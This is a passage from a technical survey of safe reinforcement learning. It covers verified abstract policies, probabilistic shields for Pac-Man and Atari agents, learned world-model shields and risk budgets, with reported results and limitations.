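The abstract model keeps the 13 stages and a count of mistakes but leaves out the choice of voice. It uses the transition probabilities for the most effective voice, just as the flag model uses the hidden crossings. At the first stage, the probability of a mistake is 0.36 without a prompt and 0.086 with the best one. An abstract policy sets how many mistakes the person can make before the system starts prompting at each stage, and how many before it calls the caregiver. Out of 10,000 random policies, 786 met the constraint with distinct results. Checking all 10,000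 took under two minutes.

| Restriction | Probability of a call, as checked | Probability of a call, after training | Prompts per wash, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.0004 | 8.31 |
| Policy A | 0.08 | 0.08 | 2.17 |
| Policy B | 0.13 | 0.13 | 1.70 |
| Policy C | 0.17 | 0.18 | 1.38 |

The unrestricted system almost never calls the caregiver, because the penalty is 300 points for a call and one point for a prompt. Changing the rewards would not easily fix this, since an agent learns to maximize its reward, not to keep a probability within a range. This time, training with the restrictions took 100 million episodes instead of one million, because the abstract policies often forbid prompts and so give the system fewer chances to compare voices.

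Policy C's deviation, 0.18 instead of 0.17, is harmless here, but it shows that the trained agent does not necessarily match the checked value. Mason and colleagues attribute the deviation to incomplete training.

### How the guarantee can fail

The guarantee covers only an agent that trained under the restrictions and still obeys them, so it excludes one already trained in the ordinary way, such as the unrestricted robot in the flag study. To check that robot, an engineer would have to follow its choices through the full MDP, whose transition probabilities are missing. Assured reinforcement learning avoids the problem by fixing in advance which rooms the robot visits and in what order. Enforcing that route still takes some detailed knowledge, because the software must recognize which individual steps lead through a forbidden doorway.

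The robot also has to learn well, because a suboptimal policy may violate the requirements, as Mason and colleagues state. Based on the camera table, a robot that made every crossing in direct view would reach the goal with probability 0.72 under policy A, 0.52 under policy B and 0.45 under policy C, so all three would fail. A robot that is still exploring the doorways will make some crossings in direct view, so the verified figure of 0.78 does not apply during training, although Mason and colleagues describe the restricted exploration as free of violations.

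A sound over-approximation would use the direct-view probabilities, and its results would hold wherever the robot crossed. But no abstract policy would pass. A robot that avoids all the cameras can collect only the flag in Room D, which gives a score of exactly 2, and the constraint requires more than 2. Any other flag requires at least two guarded crossings, and the chance of making both undetected is at best 0.85² = 0.72, which is too low. The problem is therefore solvable only under the optimistic assumption about learning.

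The verdict is just as sensitive to the engineers' numbers. If the camera between Hall B and Room C detects 7% of hidden crossings instead of 5%, policy C reaches the goal with probability 0.93⁴ = 0.748, just below the requirement. A danger missing from the model would also put the policy below the requirement. Every route to the goal passes through the doorway between Hall A and Room D, and an unlisted camera there with a 5% detection rate would reduce policy C's probability to 0.74 at best.

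Mason acknowledges that the method requires engineers to have accurate information about every transition and reward that affects the constraints. They can leave out the rest, such as where the flags lie within a room. Mason and colleagues add that no method could enforce constraints during exploration with no information about the environment. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relies on the same kind of input. It uses an abstract model of the environment's safety-relevant aspects to compute shields, which block actions that a model predicts to be unsafe. Where experts can't supply some of the probabilities, engineers can estimate them from data, as with the ghosts in Pac-Man.

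In the two case studies, the close match between checked and trained results shows that the restrictions work when the abstract model is correct. The studies can't show how often experts get such a model right, because the researchers wrote both the abstract model and the detailed simulation, and used the same probabilities in each. They chose the hand-washing probabilities themselves, according to how complex each subtask was.

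Mason tested what happens when the hand-written abstract model is wrong by altering up to four transition probabilities, along with some rewards. After each training run, the software measures how the agent performs. If the agent violates a requirement, the software corrects the abstract model from observed transitions, searches for a new abstract policy, and trains the agent again. This produced a safe policy in all 30 hand-washing experiments. It also did so in 26 of the 30 flag-collection experiments, after one to three corrections. In the other four flag-collection experiments, the search found no abstract policy that met the requirements under the corrected model.

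This repair loop finds an error only after an agent has trained and failed under the wrong model, which may be acceptable in a simulator but not in a building with real guards. It can also correct only the transitions and rewards of states already in the model, so an engineer has to rewrite the model if the robot discovers a new room.

### Two robots in a nuclear plant

Riley, Calinescu and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Quantitative Verification for Assured Multi-Agent Policies*, extend the method to two robots that patrol a simulated nuclear plant. Together they must visit each of six rooms three times without running down their batteries. One room is highly radioactive, and the risk of damage there is 0.03 for a robot that enters and leaves by Hallway A but 0.07 for one that uses Hallway D both ways. The abstract model therefore assigns the risk to the route rather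 than to the room. For battery use, it assumes the longest distance between two rooms, a more cautious choice than the hidden-view probabilities in the flag model.

PRISM found a joint policy that divides the rooms between the robots. The robots then learned within that division for 200 episodes and stayed within the battery and radiation limits. Unrestricted robots needed more than 150 episodes to complete the patrol reliably. Their final policy had the lowest radiation risk of all but broke the battery limit.

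Riley and colleagues acknowledge that their formal guarantees apply to the abstract model and may not hold if it fails to capture the real problem. In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Quantitatively Verified Constraints*, Riley (2023) adds one method for reusing earlier learning after engineers correct an inaccurate model, and another for revising the restrictions while the robots are running, in case the environment changes.

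## Pac-Man: a reduced model with ghost behaviour learned from data

Engineers may know the rules of an environment without knowing how the other agents in it will move. In the arcade game Pac-Man, for example, the player steers Pac-Man through a maze to eat dots while ghosts give chase. The map shows where Pac-Man and the ghosts can go, but not how likely a ghost is to turn left at a junction. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields*, Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020) take the map as given and estimate the probabilities of the ghosts' moves from observed play. A model checker then computes the risk of each move Pac-Man could make, and a shield blocks the riskiest ones while a model-free agent learns the game.

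### Leaving out the dots

A full MDP of the game records the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts, whose turn it is, and which dots remain. Each dot is either present or gone, so it doubles the number of states. For the classic maze, the full MDP has about 10⁵⁰ states. Jansen and colleagues drop the dots and the score, which leaves about 10¹² states in what they call the safety-relevant MDP. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* credits the same kind of reduction with making shields scale.

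In this model, the dots affect neither how the ghosts move nor when they catch Pac-Man, so the probabilities of the next positions are the same whichever dots remain. The reduced model needs no weights, unlike the one with merged doorways in the flag-collecting study, so it is valid for any policy.

The reduced model still can't reproduce the agent's own Markov chain, because the agent's moves depend on the dots, which the model leaves out. Instead, the checker can compute the lowest risk that any policy could achieve after a given move.

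### Counting the ghosts' moves

The software observes each ghost separately in small mazes. Jansen and colleagues assume that a ghost reacts to Pac-Man's rough direction and distance, so they divide the maze into zones as seen from the ghost: near or far, north or south, east or west. The software counts h(e, c), the number of times the ghost took corridor e while Pac-Man was in zone c. The estimated probability of taking e from junction v is

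B(e | v, c) = h(e, c) / Σₑ′ h(e′, c)

where the sum covers all corridors e′ that leave v. Suppose a ghost reached a junction 100 times while Pac-Man was near and to the north, and went north 70 times, east 20 times and west 10 times. The model then uses the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Because the zones don't refer to a particular maze, the results carry over to larger ones.

Using zones is an approximation, unlike dropping the dots. A ghost may react differently when Pac-Man is two squares away than when he is four squares away, even if both distances count as "near". The formula also gives probability 0 to any move the ghost never made during the observations, so the problem of rare transitions arises here too.

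The earlier preprint, *Shielded Decision-Making in MDPs* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018), suggests using Hoeffding's inequality to bound the amount of data needed. By that inequality, estimating one of these probabilities to within 0.05 with 95% confidence takes 738 observations of the same junction and zone. The published paper says that observation continued until more data seemed unlikely to change the behaviour much, but gives neither the number of observations nor a margin of error.

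### The risk of a single move

Let R(s, k) be the lowest achievable probability that a ghost catches Pac-Man within k steps from state s. It is 1 if a ghost has already caught Pac-Man, and otherwise 0 when no steps remain. The checker works backward from these values:

- On Pac-Man's turn, R(s, k) is the smallest value of R(s′, k − 1) among the states s′ that Pac-Man can move to.
- On a ghost's turn, R(s, k) is the average of R(s′, k − 1) over the ghost's possible moves, weighted by their estimated probabilities.

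Suppose the ghost follows with probability 0.7 after Pac-Man moves left, and the best escape then fails with probability 0.1. If Pac-Man is safe whenever the ghost turns away, the risk of moving left is 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07.

Jansen and colleagues use a horizon of 10 steps. Even the reduced model is too large to check at once, so for each decision the program builds a separate model of about a million states, containing only those reachable within the horizon. The program also ignores ghosts that are too far away to matter, computes the risk from each remaining ghost separately, and combines the results as if they were independent.

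This last shortcut can underestimate the risk. If Pac-Man is in a long corridor with a ghost approaching from each end, it could escape either ghost alone by running away from it. Both separate risks are therefore 0, and so is the combined estimate, even though Pac-Man cannot escape when both ghosts are present.

### A threshold relative to the safest move

The shield compares each move with the safest one available. It allows a move if

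δ × (risk of the move) ≤ (lowest risk of any available move)

where δ is a number between 0 and 1. With δ = 1, only the safest moves remain, and with δ = 0 the shield blocks nothing. The risks in this illustration are invented:

| Move | Risk within 10 steps | δ = 0.8 (limit 0.025) | δ = 0.5 (limit 0.04) | δ = 0.05 (limit 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0.02 | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| Left | 0.03 | blocked | allowed | allowed |
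| Right | 0.20 | blocked | blocked | allowed |

Each limit is the lowest risk, 0.02, divided by δ.

The relative rule always leaves at least one move. If Pac-Man is nearly trapped and the risks of its three moves are 0.30, 0.45 and 0.80, a fixed limit of 0.1 would block all three. With δ = 0.5, the relative limit is 0.6, so the shield allows "up" and "left", even though "left" carries a 45% risk.

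When a risk-free move exists, the rule's limit is 0 for any positive δ, so the shield blocks even a move with a one-in-a-million risk. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026), the relative rule allowed no risky choice on any of the four benchmarks, whatever the value of δ.

The 2018 preprint applied δ to the probability of survival instead. In the illustration, the survival probabilities are 0.98, 0.97 and 0.80, so δ = 0.5 would allow all three moves, because each has a survival probability of at least 0.49. The published paper doesn't state which δ the experiments used, and the software could lower it during play if the agent stopped making progress.

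### Results in the maze and the warehouse

The learner was a simple form of Q-learning that saw only three features: the distance to the nearest dot, whether a collision was imminent, and whether a ghost was one step away. Each dot earned 10 points and each step cost 1. Clearing the maze earned 500 points, and getting caught cost 500. These are averages over 300 training games:

| Maze | Ghosts | Model-checking calls | Time on one core | Score without / with shield | Games won without / with shield |
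|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 5,912 | 584 s | −360 / 535 | 4% / 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 5,841 | 1,072 s | −196 / 254 | 4% / 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 51,732 | 3,681 s | −221 / −41 | 1% / 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 269,426 | 19,941 s | −129 / 340 | 0% / 0% |

In the largest maze, the agent won no games even with the shield, but it survived long enough to collect far more dots. Excluding the penalty for getting caught, the average score was 840 points with the shield and 371 without it.

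The size of the improvement is uncertain because the paper reports no variation between training runs. For the 9 × 7 maze, the preprint gave win rates of 8% without the shield and 52% with it, compared with 4% and 84% in the published version. The unshielded learner is also a weak baseline, since it wins 4% of its games against a single ghost.

The second domain is a warehouse where a forklift collects packages and must avoid other forklifts. The shield covers only the crossings nearest the exit, where traffic is heaviest. The share of successful runs rose from 16% without a shield to 31% with two shielded crossings, 59% with four and 71% with eight. The average score rose from −186 to 420. Shielding more than eight crossings made little difference.

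### When the dots matter or the ghosts change

In the original arcade game, the dots do affect safety. A few are power pellets, which make the ghosts harmless for several seconds, and the red ghost speeds up once few dots remain. The reduced model includes neither effect. Omitting the pellets would only make a shield too cautious, but omitting the speed increase would make it underestimate the danger. An engineer who knew about the increase could build a second model for the faster ghost and switch to a shield based on it when the ghost speeds up.

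Four of the five original researchers discuss this limitation in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025). They say that a shield's guarantees always depend on its model, and that a shield can't prevent a danger the model leaves out.

A similar problem arises if the ghosts behave differently from how they did in the data. If the estimated probabilities are wrong by up to 0.05 at each ghost move, Lobel and Parr's limit allows an error of up to 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40 in the risk after ten such moves, which can make a dangerous move look safe. *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty* (Pranger, Bloem and colleagues, 2020) presents a method that updates the abstract model and the shield from observations while the system runs, and demonstrates it on urban traffic control. Such a shield still needs time to detect a change.

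### Danger beyond ten steps

Jansen and colleagues attribute the poor win rates against three and four ghosts to the ten-step horizon, which is too short for Pac-Man to avoid being surrounded. They did not use a longer horizon because errors in the estimated probabilities accumulate and because, with no time limit, the probability of getting caught is often 1 whatever Pac-Man does.

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) compares different horizons in two environments. In the first, an agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one, each 100 steps long. With horizons of 6 to 75 steps, the shielded agent took the dangerous road and came to harm in 40.1% of episodes. With a horizon of 100 steps, it took the safe road and was never harmed. In the second, an agent collects rewards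 near a gravity well. Raising the horizon from 6 to 200 steps cut the rate of unsafe episodes from 47.1% to 1.5%, but the average reward fell from 24.6 to 1.2.

Könighofer and colleagues suggest setting the horizon to the length of the mission or the battery's expected life. This works if the model is accurate enough over that time and small enough to check.

### Small risks that add up

Even with a perfect model and a long enough horizon, the shield doesn't limit the agent's total risk. The risk of a move is calculated as if the agent will play as safely as possible afterwards, but the shield lets it take another risk on the next turn. In a four-step example from Könighofer and colleagues, action A is safe at each step, action B leads to a bad state with probability 0.1, and the total risk must not exceed 0.1. A shield that considers only future risk allows B every time, because the agent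 could always switch to A from then on. An agent that chooses B four times fails with probability 1 − 0.9⁴ = 0.34.

Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a series of bad choices can break the requirement, and they describe a stricter shield that assumes the worst possible choices after each move. Its risk estimates would hold whatever the agent did later, but it might leave the agent with no moves. Könighofer and colleagues keep the more lenient design because shields that account for past risk tend to be overcautious and hard to compute.

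Heck and colleagues prove that a shield cannot always guarantee a limit on total risk and also leave alone every policy that meets the limit. Suppose an agent enters one of two rooms, each with probability 0.5, and each room offers a safe action and a fatal one. If the total risk must not exceed 0.5, a policy may take the fatal action in one room but not in both. The shield observes only the room that the agent has reached. If it blocks the fatal action there, it may interfere with an acceptable policy, but if it allows the action in both rooms, an agent that takes it in both is certain to die.

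Their own shields prioritise the limit. One version starts by allowing only the safest actions. After each episode, it adds actions the agent tried to take, as long as the worst policy the shield would then allow still meets the limit. In a power-management benchmark with a limit of 0.01, an agent that ignored safety had a failure probability of 0.479. A variant of the relative rule, based on differences instead of ratios, blocked nothing. The new shield reduced the probability to 0.010 and still allowed 79% of the actions, but it requires a complete and correct MDP.

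### Estimating the probabilities during training

Brorholt and colleagues' method requires less prior knowledge. It must be given the possible transitions, but not their probabilities. As a Q-learning agent explores, the software counts the outcomes of the agent's actions and computes a new shield from the counts every 1,000 episodes.

The software can give each transition a range of probabilities instead of a single number, as in the cautious model of the ledge, and narrow the range as data accumulate. If an action's risk lies between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, a cautious shield blocks the action. Every possible transition keeps a probability above zero, so the model would not treat a ghost's move as impossible just because nobody had seen it. For Pac-Man, the list of possible transitions could come directly from the map.

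In the gravity environment, the unshielded agents' final policies were unsafe in 99.2% of episodes. The learned shield reduced this to about 4%, close to the 4.5% for a shield with the true probabilities, but agents using the learned shield earned less than half the reward. In the environment closest to Pac-Man, an aircraft avoids another plane that changes altitude at random. The estimates improved most slowly there because learning how an opponent moves takes more data. The final policies were unsafe in 8.3% of episodes, although the shield was set to accept a risk of 5% per decision.

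The method also allows accidents during training, because the agent ignores the shield on 5% of its steps. If it always obeyed the shield, it might never gather the data it needs to learn that an apparently risky route is safe. All five test environments were small, with at most 2,000 states.

In *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) avoid exploration by computing the shield from a fixed dataset. They call a ready-made safety model "generally unrealistic to assume", but they still need to know which transitions are possible and which states are unsafe. They estimate a range for each transition probability, such that all the ranges contain the true values at once with a chosen level of confidence. Narrow ranges need a lot of data. With 1,000 observations of an action and an error probability of 0.001 for each transition,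 a range extends about 0.06 on either side of the estimate, which is too wide to show that an action's risk is below 1%.

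## Atari agents: the emulator, and then a learned simulator, as the model

For Pac-Man, the map gave the possible moves and observed play gave their probabilities. Most Atari 2600 games provide neither in a readable form, because their rules are written in machine code, which an emulator called Stella executes. The Arcade Learning Environment, the standard software for training agents on these games, treats Stella as a black box. It sends in one of 18 joystick actions and reads out the next screen, the score and the number of lives. Users can therefore execute a transition, but they have no list of transitions to give to a model checker.

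Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2021), in *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, showed that trained agents can be checked just by executing transitions in the emulator. They then used the emulator to build a shield that tries out actions before the agent takes them.

### Labelling states by lives, score and pixels

A game's state consists of 128 bytes of memory plus some registers and timers. The memory alone can take about 10³⁰⁸ different values, and nothing in it marks a state as a collision or a fall. Giacobbe and colleagues found the bytes hard to interpret even for simple properties, so they labelled each state from the emulator's output instead.

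The easiest labels use the life counter. A state is unsafe if the counter has just dropped. Other labels use the score. In Boxing, the agent loses a point for each hit from the opponent, and 100 hits are a knockout, so a state is unsafe once the agent has lost 100 points in total. For the remaining labels, a program checks the screen for particular colours in particular places or tracks an object.

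Assault needs a pixel label. The player shoots at alien ships with a gun that overheats if it fires too often. Overheating and being hit by an enemy laser each cost a life, so they can't be told apart from the life counter, and the program reads the heat bar at the bottom of the screen. Pixel labels took the most work and are the most prone to mistakes, and a wrong label makes the verdict wrong even if the emulator is perfect.

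The researchers wrote 43 properties for about 30 games, a choice they call highly subjective. They classed some as shallow, meaning that any violation can still be avoided at some point in the ten frames before it. Overheating, for example, can be prevented at the last moment by not firing. They classed others, such as not missing all the pins in Bowling, as minimal, meaning that a player who violates them can't reach a tenth of a typical human score. Their code repository, *bounded-prescience*, provides labelled versions of the games.

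### Thirty paths per game

In the emulator, the same state and action always lead to the same next state. The trained agents are also deterministic, so each state in the closed loop has exactly one successor. Runs differ only in their starting state, because the software lets the game run for a random number of frames with no input (a "no-op") before the agent takes over. Giacobbe and colleagues used 30 such starting states, ran the game to its end from each one, and checked the label of every state along the way.

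Because the paths never branch, these 30 runs visit every state that the agent can reach from those starts. Each episode lasts at most five minutes, or 18,000 frames at 60 frames per second, so the runs contain at most 540,000 frames. The runs also give the probability of failure that a model checker would compute. Each start leads to failure with probability 0 or 1, so if three of the 30 equally likely starts lead to an unsafe state, `P=? [ F "unsafe" ]` is exactly 0.1.

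Giacobbe and colleagues tested seven agents, trained with five algorithms from 2015 to 2018, on 43 properties each, for a total of 301 analyses. All 30 paths were safe in 72 of the analyses (24%). All seven agents violated the same 24 properties, and only four properties held for all seven. Three of those four are minimal, so an agent that learns to score at all tends to satisfy them. In most analyses, either all 30 paths were safe or none were.

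These figures describe an earlier generation of agents, but they also show how well reward indicates safety. The correlation between an agent's reward and its share of safe paths was 0.69, so agents with higher rewards were usually safer, but none of the algorithms reached a safety score of 50%. All seven agents overheated the gun in Assault, although avoiding this takes no planning. Firing earns points, so an agent that sometimes loses a life to overheating can still score well on average. When the researchers later prevented such violations, average rewards rose only marginally, which may explain why training had not eliminated them.

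### A shield that looks five steps ahead

An emulator can save its state and return to it later, so a program can try out actions and then undo them. Giacobbe and colleagues' bounded-prescience shield does this before every move:

1. It saves the current state and simulates the next five steps with the agent's own choices.
2. If all of the resulting states are safe, it restores the saved state and lets the agent act.
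3. Otherwise, it searches for other actions that can begin a safe sequence of five steps.
4. It picks the one the agent ranks highest. If there is none, the agent's original choice goes ahead.

With 18 actions and five steps, there are up to 18⁵ = 1,889,568 sequences. The search rarely tries them all, because the agent's choices are usually safe for the next few steps and the shield stores the unsafe sequences it has found. In the worst case, though, ten steps would require searching about 3.6 trillion sequences. The Pac-Man shield could look ten steps ahead because its checker computed one value per state instead of following every sequence.

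The researchers added the five-step shield to DQN and IQN without retraining them. Both agents then satisfied all the shallow properties on all 30 paths, including the one about overheating. The shield also fixed violations of some harder properties that the agents had already satisfied on most paths. With or without the shield, DQN violated 26 properties on every path and IQN violated 21.

The shield cannot prevent the player from missing all the pins in Bowling, because it looks only five steps ahead and the ball takes hundreds of frames to roll down the lane. A bad throw leads to no unsafe state within five steps, so the shield allows it. By the time a miss appears within that range, no action can prevent it, and the shield returns control to the agent. Looking 100 steps ahead would mean checking up to 10¹²⁵ action sequences.

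### What "exact" covers

Giacobbe and colleagues call their method exact, and the model matches reality because a game-playing agent's real environment is the emulator itself. But the result holds only for these 30 starts, these labels and this emulator, with no randomness after the start.

Many researchers now train Atari agents with "sticky actions", where the software ignores the agent's choice with probability 0.25 and repeats the previous action. Each state can then have two successors, and 30 decisions can produce about a billion paths, so 30 runs would no longer be exhaustive. If all 30 were safe, an engineer could conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 10% of runs fail.

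Sticky actions would also weaken the shield, which relies on the game carrying out the action the shield selects. Suppose the gun in Assault is one shot away from overheating and the agent has just fired. The shield selects an action that doesn't fire, but the software may repeat the shot. A shield for this version of the game would have to intervene earlier and account for the probability that an action repeats.

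### A simulator learned from play

A robot in a building has no emulator that can save and restore the state of the world, so Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration*, replaced the emulator with a learned simulator. They still used the safety labels from Giacobbe and colleagues, so the agent finds out after each step whether the state was unsafe, but it can't try out an action without taking it.

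The learned simulator is DreamerV2, a world model made up of neural networks that learn from recorded play to predict what happens next. One network compresses the screen and the history of the game into a list of numbers called the latent state. Another predicts the next latent state from the current one and the chosen action. Training adjusts the networks to bring this prediction closer to the latent state computed once the next screen is available. The program can then "roll out" the model, feeding each prediction back in to generate a possible future without running the game.

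Goodall and Belardinelli added a network that predicts a cost, which is zero in safe states and a fixed amount in unsafe ones. They also trained a task policy to maximise the score and a backup policy to minimise only the cost. Before each move, the shield simulates 512 futures under the task policy, each 15 steps long. If at least 99% of them are safe, the task policy acts; otherwise, the backup policy takes over.

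Errors build up when a model runs on its own predictions, so the shield simulates at most 15 steps. To cover 30 steps, about two seconds of play, it uses two more trained networks, called safety critics, to estimate the cost that would follow from the last simulated state. It takes the lower of the two estimates, because exaggerated costs would make it too cautious. In the paper's illustration, a robot that looks only two squares ahead steps onto a conveyor belt that ends in a vat of acid. A critic can learn from earlier accidents that the belt itself is dangerous.

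The critics mainly catch nearly certain dangers, as on the belt. The shield counts a future as unsafe only if its estimated cost reaches about 97% of the cost of an immediate violation. If the last simulated state has an even chance of leading to a violation, the critics should estimate about half the full cost, so the shield counts that future as safe.

### What the sampling bound guarantees

Goodall and Belardinelli derive a PAC-style bound on the number of simulated futures. To estimate the probability of staying safe to within ε, with confidence 1 − δ, the shield needs

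m ≥ (1 / 2ε²) ln(2/δ)

futures. With their ε of 0.09 and a confidence of 90%, this comes to 185. The margin ε also explains the limit of 99%. The researchers wanted at least a 90% probability of safety, and they added 9 percentage points to allow for sampling error.

The bound assumes that the futures come from the true environment. When they come from a world model, the bound guarantees only that the shield has measured the model's prediction accurately. If the model has never learned that enemies can appear from the left, all 512 futures may be safe and the agent may still be hit.

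*Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), by the same researchers, extends the bound to learned models. The extended bound requires four times as many futures, 740 instead of 185, and a sufficiently accurate model. In every state, the total variation distance between the predicted and true distributions of next states must be at most ε/n, where n is the number of steps the shield looks ahead. This distance is the largest error in the predicted probability of any set of next states. For ε = 0.09 and 30 steps, the limit is 0.003.

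An engineer can meet this condition by counting, but only in small environments. Goodall and Belardinelli prove that the estimates in a given state are good enough if the agent has tried every action it might plausibly take there at least

(|S|² / α²) ln(2|A||S| / δ)

times, where |S| is the number of states, |A| the number of actions and α the permitted distance. In a grid where each move has four possible results, they replace |S| with 4. With four actions, α = 0.003 and δ = 0.1, that still means about 10 million trials of each action in each state.

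For Atari games, the condition remains an assumption. The researchers call it quite strong and suggest that it may need to hold only in the states that matter for safety. They also prove that the distance between true and predicted latent states limits the distance between the underlying game states. Training the world model reduces a quantity of the first kind, so it works in the right direction, but it doesn't reveal how much error is left. (A later section covers smaller, discrete latent models whose distance from the environment can be bounded.)

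### Violations with and without the learned shield

In the first study, the shield reduced violations during training from 11,726 to 8,579 in Assault and from 15,697 to 4,889 in Seaquest, where a submarine rescues divers and must surface for air. The best score rose from 34,753 to 57,504 in Assault but fell from 11,400 to 7,040 in Seaquest. Each figure comes from a single training run of 40 million frames, and the researchers call the results preliminary.

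The second study used a newer world model, DreamerV3, and five games with sticky actions. It also had only one run per game:

| Game | Violations without / with shield | Best score without / with shield |
|---|---|---|
| Assault | 18,745 / 12,638 | 14,738 / 44,467 |
| Double Dunk | 877,499 / 66,248 | 24 / 24 |
| Enduro | 167,933 / 132,147 | 2,369 / 2,367 |
| Kung-Fu Master | 427,476 / 10,936 | 97,000 / 117,200 |
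| Seaquest | 73,641 / 40,147 | 4,860 / 145,550 |

The shield reduced violations in every game, by 97% in Kung-Fu Master but only 21% in Enduro. In Enduro, two older model-free agents without a shield had fewer violations (129,012 and 108,000) than the shielded agent. The higher scores are probably due to the choice of games, since a player who stays alive in these games has more time to score.

Even the best result in the table includes thousands of violations. The world model, the critics and the backup policy all start untrained and learn what is dangerous partly from accidents. Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge that there are few guarantees early in training, and they suggest starting from recorded or expert data. The emulator-based shield doesn't need to learn this way, but they considered it too unwieldy to run during training.

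### Robots that steer and brake

The two policies can work against each other when safety and score conflict. In *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2024) tested the method on Safety Gym, where simulated vehicles must drive past hazards to a goal. The task policy steers the vehicle straight through a hazard, the shield makes it brake, and the task policy then steers it in the same direction again. To break this cycle, they penalised the task policy for predicted costs, so that it learned to plan a detour.

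With the simplest version of this penalty, the agent committed 9,354 violations on the easiest course, compared with 24,996 for a DreamerV3 agent that had a safety penalty but no shield. Its average return was slightly lower, at 17.3 instead of 19.2. These figures are averages over five runs of a million frames. In a run ten times as long, the simplest version became unstable, while two more elaborate versions were steadier.

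The states are now continuous, so the paper measures the model's error by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which must be at most ε²/(2n²) in every state. For ε = 0.09 and 30 steps, the limit is 0.0000045. The divergence is infinite if the model treats a possible transition as impossible, so meeting the limit guarantees that the model has no missing transitions, a guarantee that no finite record can give.

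In 2026, Goodall and Belardinelli's *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* replaced the neural world model with Gaussian processes, a statistical method that gives each prediction a margin of error, which widens where data are scarce. The shield checks whether a simple backup controller could bring the system back to safety after the proposed action. It calculates a region that should contain the system at each step, rather than sampling futures. It permits the action if every region avoids danger and the last one lies inside a set of states where the backup controller can keep the system indefinitely.

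Unlike the Pac-Man shield, this shield also limits the total risk of a run. Each step has a small risk allowance, and these add up to the limit for the whole run. For a simulated hopping robot, the allowance was 0.0001 per step over 1,000 steps, so the probability of a violation should be at most 0.1.

By the end of training, the measured safety probability was 1.000 on all ten tasks, although some violations occurred early on, before the model was well calibrated. The guarantee assumes accurate margins of error and roughly bell-shaped uncertainty. It also requires a backup controller and its safe set to be supplied in advance, which takes some knowledge of the dynamics. For the hopping robot, that set was so small that the shield overrode the learned policy at every step, although the robot collected the full reward for staying upright.

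### A risk budget for learned shields

Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, combine the risk allowances with a backup policy that the agent learns. Their earlier Atari shields estimated what would happen if the agent kept following the task policy. RECREG estimates what would happen if the agent took the proposed action once and then followed the backup policy, so it can permit a risky action if the backup policy can recover from it.

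It comes in three versions. The first takes the transition probabilities as given. The second counts transitions during training, like the shield of Brorholt and colleagues, and model-checks the result. The third has no transition model and instead keeps a table of the probability that a violation follows within a fixed number of steps. It updates this table from experience, much as Q-learning updates its values.

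For small environments, the researchers prove that the first version respects the risk limit from the start of training. The second does so with high probability once the agent has tried every action in every state often enough. The third converges to the correct probabilities only with unlimited experience. All three proofs assume that if an action is too risky, the danger shows up within a known number of steps. For example, a car that is too close to an obstacle to stop soon hits it. Without this time limit, no amount of data would be enough.

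Equal allowances can make the shield very cautious. If a four-step task has a total risk limit of 0.1, each step gets 0.025, and the shield never allows an action with a risk of 0.1, even though taking it once would stay within the limit. RECREG can instead keep a running budget and deduct only each action's immediate risk.

The researchers again used DreamerV3 for larger environments. They tested two rules in Seaquest, with sticky actions and five training runs for each method. The first rule forbids getting hit, running out of oxygen and surfacing without a diver. The second requires the submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver.

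| Method | Score, first rule | Violation rate, first rule | Score, second rule | Violation rate, second rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3, no shield | 2,440 | 0.00053 | 2,440 | 0.00179 |
| Shield from 2023 | 2,350 | 0.00042 | 2,480 | 0.00020 |
| RECREG | 3,140 | 0.00044 | 2,700 | 0.00025 |

Under the second rule, both shields cut violations by more than 85%. Under the first rule, the difference in violations was small compared with the variation between runs, partly because an agent that plays well already follows most of that rule. RECREG had the highest average scores, but not the fewest violations. Both shields roughly doubled the training time.

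The proven limit on total risk does not carry over to these Seaquest runs. Goodall and Belardinelli say it would hold if the learned dynamics were accurate enough, but they set the allowance to 0.01 for every step. An episode can last 27,000 steps, so the allowances can add up to 270, which does not limit the risk because a probability can never exceed 1.

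## Controllers with known equations of motion: abstractions that bound every case

For many machines, engineers already have the transition model that a learned simulator can only approximate. Equations of motion give the next position and speed of a pendulum, a cart or a car for any current state and action. An agent can learn to control such a machine by trial and error, without the equations, and a verifier can then use them to check the agent. *Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity* (Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker, 2021) takes this approach, checking agents trained by any method, including model-free ones, against a separate model of the environment.

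Positions and speeds are continuous, so a guarantee for a pendulum has to cover infinitely many starting angles. A program can follow every path from one exact starting state. If a random fault gives each step two possible outcomes, for example, seven steps produce at most 2⁷ = 128 paths. But it can't repeat this for infinitely many states, so verifiers compute with whole regions of states at once. They build a sound over-approximation, which means the risk they calculate may be too high but is never too low for the given equations.

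### A pendulum and a cart with faulty motors

Bacci and Parker (2020), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, verified controllers whose motors sometimes misfire. With probability 0.2, the motor executes an action twice in a single time step. One controller keeps a pendulum upright by pushing it left or right, and the other balances a pole on a moving cart. Both are neural networks trained with deep Q-learning. The verification works as follows:

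1. The software covers the starting states with boxes. For the pendulum, a box is a range of angles combined with a range of angular velocities.
2. Like a step-wise verifier, it passes each box through the network as ranges, and it keeps halving the box until the network chooses the same action throughout each piece.
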